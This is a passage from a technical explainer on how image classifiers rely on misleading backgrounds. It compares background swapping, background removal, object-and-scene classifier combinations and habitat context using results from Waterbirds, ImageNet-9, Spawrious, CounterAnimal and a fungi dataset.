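Every method in the table requires someone to suspect the background, or at least to have labelled images to check for it. Automatic feature reweighting, a successor of last-layer retraining, reduces the labelling needed by giving more weight to held-out images on which the network has a high loss. In Zaazou and Thomas' 2026 comparison, it reached 89.1% on Waterbirds with CLIP, about two points less than retraining on a balanced set. The comparison doesn't include group DRO or Just Train Twice, so it doesn't show how they compare with the newer methods.

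In zero-shot classification, one can try to reduce the background's influence without labels or training. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the wording of the class names separately for each image. It compares the image with each class name in many sentence templates and measures the difference between the highest and lowest match for each template. It then averages the answers from the templates with the largest differences, on the assumption that a template that separates the classes clearly is less affected by scenery.

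On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9% on average over five models. Two rival methods that use information about the misleading cue reached 41.5% and 38.4%. For one of the five models, ALIGN, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.0%. One reason to expect only modest gains is that, with two classes, the difference between the highest and lowest match is just how much better one class matches than the other, and a forest can make the wrong class match much better.

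The test procedure may matter more than the method. Ye and colleagues measured 27.6% for an unmodified CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 network and 47.8% with their method. Rubinstein and colleagues got 83.6% from the same type of network without any correction.

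## Does removing or replacing the background solve the problem, and what is lost?

Developers can also change the photographs. Swapping backgrounds in the training images breaks the link between scenery and label before a classifier can learn it. Removing the background from each new photograph keeps a classifier that already relies on scenery from using it. Both methods need a program to separate the object from its background, and both may lose some useful information.

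### Training on random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each network on all the versions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The network in the last row trained on about four times as many photographs as the others:

| Training images | Original | Same-class background | Random background | Next-class background | No object (tiled) |
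|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next-class backgrounds | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |
| Originals, larger set | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 43.6 |

Training on random backgrounds removed the 20.2-point background gap. Accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose by 18 points (the paper's text says 17.3). On images without an object, the network was right 14.6% of the time, little better than the 11% expected from guessing. But its accuracy on original photographs fell by 12.7 points, from 86.0% to 73.2%.

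Most of that loss probably comes from training on cut-outs, with their ragged edges, and testing on whole photographs, rather than from ignoring context. The network in the second row also trained on cut-and-pasted objects, but with backgrounds from the right class, and its accuracy on the originals was 10.9 points lower than the first network's. Making the backgrounds random lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points. Adding unaltered photographs to the training set should therefore help, and Kirichenko and colleagues found only a slight loss when half of their retraining images were originals.

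The new backgrounds also have to be random, because a network can learn from backgrounds that are wrong in a consistent way. The network in the fourth row was trained only on images that placed each object on a background from the next class in a fixed order. It learned to treat an insect's background as evidence for the class before "insect". It did well on images that followed this pattern, but on images with the object removed, it was right less often than chance.

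The network trained on the larger set of ordinary photographs had the best results on both original images and random backgrounds. It still had a background gap of 14.3 points, but it classified more objects correctly on random backgrounds than the network with no gap, so a small gap alone does not make a good classifier. The comparison omits the obvious combination of a larger training set and random backgrounds.

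### Swapping backgrounds automatically

For ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues could use boxes that people had already drawn around the objects. Most datasets have no such boxes. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, need them for only a few hundred images. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

1. A person divides some of the training images into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in just over four hours.
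2. A small network learns from these examples to mark the object in all the other training images.
3. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. During training, the program keeps pasting objects onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. It also resizes, moves and rotates the objects.

The small network produces two outlines for each image. The tighter one selects the bird with little surrounding scenery, and the looser one marks the area to remove from the background so that no part of the bird remains. A leftover wing could become a misleading clue or lead the generator to draw another bird.

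The method uses each image's class in place of a background label, so nobody has to record which background each image shows. This works because waterbirds are nearly always on water in the training images, and a background taken from a landbird image will almost certainly be land.

Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds, both with the 240 exceptions and without them. Worst-group accuracy in percent was:

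| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 78.6 | 22.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | About 93 | 92.2 |

When the training images included no exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background, the methods that depend on such exceptions did worse than ordinary training. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method also alters objects and backgrounds, but needs an exact outline of every training object. AutoBackSwap did better with rough outlines of 6% of them.

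The comparison somewhat understates how well the other methods can perform. Roder and Schweighofer didn't let any method use group labels to decide when to stop training, and their result for group DRO is about 9 points below the one Sagawa and colleagues reported. The 15.1% for last-layer retraining applies only when no balanced images are available, and Kirichenko and colleagues reached 89.9% with a balanced set.

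Marking too many squares as "bird" hardly affected AutoBackSwap's accuracy, but marking only the squares that the bird filled completely lowered it sharply, presumably because beaks and feet then ended up in the background. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares also did much worse. The image generator mattered less, since filling each hole with the image's average colour instead lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

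More general ways of altering images, which do not separate the object from the scene, did not help. Roder and Schweighofer tried blending pairs of photographs, pasting rectangles from one into another, and shifting colours. Without exceptions, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that it strengthened the network's bias towards the background.

Results on two other datasets varied more. On one, which shows four types of vehicle in four settings, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. The other, Spawrious, has six versions with different pairings of dog breeds and backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 72.5% on one version and from 51.3% to 64.3% on another, but stayed at about 89% on a third. A large outlining program produced the example outlines for both datasets, so only the Waterbirds test shows what a few hours of manual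 work can achieve.

All three datasets are artificial. The Waterbirds test images are birds pasted onto scenes, much like the training images that AutoBackSwap creates. The method may help less with real photographs of deer on beaches, where light and shadow on the animal match the scene. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that it can produce implausible combinations and does nothing about misleading features of the object itself. They didn't test whether it helps with two background cues at once, as in UrbanCars. It might, because if a person marks only the car, the fire hydrant counts as background and the method swaps it along with the alley.

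### Removing the background from each new photograph

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can change the images it receives. Rubinstein and colleagues did this with the grey backgrounds and enlarged objects from their re-analysis of CounterAnimal. Photographs usually contain several objects, so the program also has to select which one to classify.

They tried two ways of choosing. One relies on the correct label, so it shows only what the method could achieve if the choice of object were solved. The other uses five CLIP models and picks the object about which they are least uncertain on average. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

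H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C)

Here p₁ to p_C are the probabilities that a model gives to the C classes. H is 0 when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

The table shows the results for a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 network. The figures for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracy, and those for ImageNet-9 are ordinary accuracy, all in percent:

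| Test | Whole photograph | Object chosen without the label | Object chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |

The gain from removing the background on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2 when the program that outlines the object isn't given the correct label. On ImageNet-9, removing the background lowers accuracy, even though the dataset's random backgrounds provide no useful information. Accuracy falls further, to 84.0%, when a weaker program draws the outlines.

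Choosing with the label may also raise accuracy for reasons other than finding the right object. Waterbirds has only two classes. If the program outlined five things in a picture and the classifier guessed at random on each, at least one guess would be right 97% of the time, and choosing the outline that best fits the correct label would select a right answer whenever there was one. The classifier's answers for real outlines aren't independent random guesses, and Rubinstein and colleagues argue that choosing with the label is very close to classifying the true object. But on ImageNet photographs, the two ways of choosing were almost equally good at telling the true object from everything else. If finding the object were all that mattered, one would expect their results in the table to be more similar.

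*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) describes another way to choose the object without knowing its label. A detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a score w for how much it looks like an object of any kind. The classifier then labels the contents of each box with a confidence p. The program picks the box with the highest w × p. This avoids both boxes that show only part of an object and objects that the classifier can't name.

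They tested this with a small ConvNeXt network that had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They also tried simply cutting off the edges of each photograph and keeping the middle. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs that show objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Accuracy in percent was:

| Test | Whole photograph | Middle only | Chosen box only |
|---|---|---|---|
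| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.9 | 82.2 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 87.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 71.6 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 13.8 | 30.0 |

On ObjectNet and the hard CounterAnimal photographs, most of the gain comes from cropping the edges, without locating the object. Cropping also enlarges a central object, so part of the benefit credited to removing the background may come from enlargement. The detector made a large difference on ImageNet-A because the objects there are often small and may be anywhere in the picture.

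Asking a model to ignore the background is simpler still, but it has worked less well. Roder and Schweighofer gave this instruction to Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% on Waterbirds. The model performed much worse without the instruction.

### What the background is good for

Removing the background can also remove the best available evidence of what an object is. Janouskova and colleagues show a photograph in which a CLIP model recognises a car with 80% confidence. When they crop the picture tightly to the car, the model labels it a "plug". They also give an example of the opposite effect, in which the model labels an apple a tennis ball with 89% confidence in the full picture but recognises it with 99% confidence when the picture is cropped. They chose both pictures as illustrations, so the examples don't show which case is more common.

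People also use the surroundings to identify objects in cluttered or ambiguous scenes, according to research on human vision cited by Janouskova and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues add that a background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. But people seem to get much less from the background than networks can. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, volunteers did slightly better than a network when they saw only the object, but less than half as well as the network when they saw only the background. That test doesn't measure how people weigh the object and the background when both are visible, which is what matters for recognizing a horse in a forest.

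When a classifier sees only part of an image, it is hard to separate the effect of losing context from the effect of picking the wrong object. On Hard ImageNet, which contains classes such as skis and snorkels that have unusually strong scenery, SigLIP 2's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 57.3% when it saw only the box the detector chose. In an earlier test, Janouskova and colleagues used the correct label to find the object, and SigLIP 2's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 92.8%. That test was easier overall, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the detector's mistakes, rather than the missing scenery, cause much of the larger drop. Janouskova and colleagues also name finding the object as the main limit of their method.

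Fungi are a better example of useful context, because many species grow only in certain places. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas used a collection of fungus photographs with records of where and when each specimen was found (*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, 2024). They multiplied the classifier's probability for each species by a factor that depends on how common the species is in the recorded habitat. Suppose two species look equally likely in a photograph, and one is three times as common under spruce trees, relative to its overall frequency. If the specimen was recorded under spruce, the probability of that species rises from 50% to 75%.

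When a classifier that saw only the fungus was also given a written record of the habitat, its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.2%. The month and the material the fungus grew on each added 1.8 points. These figures are averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A classifier that saw the whole photograph gained slightly less from the habitat record, 3.8 points, perhaps because it could already see some of the habitat. A written record also can't introduce accidental details of the photograph, such as the colour of someone's gloves.

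### Classifying the object and the scene separately

A program can use two classifiers and combine their answers with a simple rule. One trains only on cropped objects, so it has little chance to learn the scenery. The other trains on the background or the whole photograph. Janouskova and colleagues first proposed this approach in *Segment to Recognize Robustly* (2024).

The choice of rule matters a great deal. The 2024 work compares several, including these:

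- **More confident:** use the answer of whichever classifier is more confident.
- **Learned weights:** learn from data how much to trust each classifier for each class.
- **Object first:** use the object classifier's answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise the answer of the more confident classifier.

The table shows accuracy in percent on the fungi, whose surroundings are often informative, and on Spawrious, where the dogs' backgrounds change between training and testing:

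| Method | Fungi | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph only | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Object only | 43.1 | 91.3 |
| Both, more confident | 45.2 | 76.7 |
| Both, learned weights | 48.3 | 77.0 |
| Both, object first | 44.7 | 91.3 |

On Spawrious, the whole-photograph classifier is often confident and wrong, so under the first two rules its answer can override the object classifier's. The object-first rule prevents this and keeps the full 91.3%. However, it gains less on the fungi, where the object classifier is sometimes confidently wrong and the rule doesn't use the surroundings to correct it.

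Developers can't rely on ordinary validation images to choose a rule. In Spawrious, the validation images had the same backgrounds as the training images, and the whole-photograph classifier was right on 99.9% of them. When Janouskova and colleagues picked the rule that did best on the validation images, accuracy on the test images was 43.0%, no better than using the whole photograph alone. Testing a rule requires images in which the background misleads the classifier, and most of the training methods require such images too.

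The 5-point gain on the fungi could come simply from combining two separately trained classifiers, which tends to help because they make different mistakes. Two whole-photograph classifiers together reached 48.5%, slightly more than the best combination of object and whole photograph. So the gain doesn't show that separating the object from its surroundings helps there. The habitat records are better evidence for the value of context because they add information that the photograph may not contain.

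One result in the 2024 revision can't be correct. The revision reports that BioCLIP was right on 18.6% of the fungi with the whole photograph and 16.9% with the object alone, but on 37.8% when the program used the more confident of the two answers. Since that rule always chooses one of the two answers, it can be right on at most 18.6% + 16.9% = 35.5% of the fungi, and would reach that only if the two classifiers were never right on the same photograph and the rule always picked the right answer. The revision's introduction and conclusion highlight this doubling, but the 2025 paper reports only a slight improvement.

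The 2025 version uses one fixed rule that needs no tuning. It compares w × p for the chosen box with w₁ × p_whole, where w₁ is the highest object score in the picture and p_whole is the classifier's confidence on the whole photograph. The higher of the two decides the answer. With SigLIP 2, accuracy in percent was:

| Test | Whole photograph | Chosen box | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
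| Hard ImageNet | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ObjectNet | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The combination is more accurate than the whole photograph alone on every dataset except Hard ImageNet, and it recovers nearly all the accuracy that SigLIP 2 lost when it was given only the box. The gains over the whole photograph are small, at most 5 points, and Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement comes simply from combining two answers.

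The rule protects less well when a classifier has learned very misleading scenery. With a ConvNeXt network trained on Spawrious, accuracy was 37.9% using the whole photograph, 94.3% using the object alone and 83.0% using both. Adding the whole photograph to the object lowered accuracy by about 11 points because the rule lets a confident answer based on the scenery override a correct one based on the dog.

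None of these tests includes photographs of a forest with no animal in it. Every test picture contains an object from one of the classes, and the program has to choose a class. If the detector finds nothing, the method classifies the whole photograph, so its answer for an empty forest would depend only on the scenery. A camera-trap program would need a "no animal" option.

### When is context safe to use?

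Whether a classifier should use a particular cue depends on its task. Janouskova and colleagues give the example of a dog photographed with its owners. The owners are excellent evidence for identifying that individual dog, but they are irrelevant to naming its breed. A classifier that learned to associate them with one breed would misclassify their next dog if it were a different breed.

In another of their examples, a classifier confidently and correctly named a species of fungus even when the fungus was masked out, probably because a hand was visible and a training photograph from a different year showed a very similar view. Such cues could be useful for sorting one collector's photographs, but relying on them is dangerous for someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom. Janouskova and colleagues warn against eating it if the object classifier is uncertain, however confident the other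 classifiers are. The same person might reasonably use the habitat as evidence, because the link between a species and its habitat doesn't depend on who took the photograph.

These cases suggest that context is safe to use if its link to the label will hold wherever the classifier is used, and if it can't overrule clear evidence from the object. A fungus's habitat can meet the first condition, at least within the region where people collected the records, but the hand in the photograph doesn't. The background of a fixed camera may meet it, but only until someone moves the camera.

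The second condition limits the damage if the first turns out to be wrong. In the deer and horse calculation, the forest adds 2.94 to the log-odds for "deer" and a horse's head subtracts 2.20, so the classifier answers "deer". Suppose a developer limits the scenery's contribution to 1 in either direction. A horse in a forest with its head visible then gets a total of −1.20, which makes "deer" only 23% likely, and the classifier answers "horse". If the animal is too blurred to provide any evidence, the forest still makes "deer" 73% likely.

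This protection has a cost in familiar places. With the limit, the classifier always follows the head and is right 90% of the time. Without it, the classifier follows the scenery, and is right 95% of the time where the usual link holds and 50% of the time where scenery and species are unrelated. If q is the share of photographs from places of the second kind, the limit pays off when

0.90 > 0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q

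which is true when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. A developer who expects fewer such photographs would get more correct answers overall by letting the forest decide, but nearly all the horses in forests would then be labelled "deer". If those errors are costly, the limit can be worthwhile even when unusual scenery is rare.

Developers can check the second condition by pasting clearly visible objects onto backgrounds from other classes and seeing whether the classifier's answers change. Pasting can itself cause errors, so they should also paste the same objects onto suitable backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did. Checking the first condition is harder because it requires photographs from the places where people will use the classifier.
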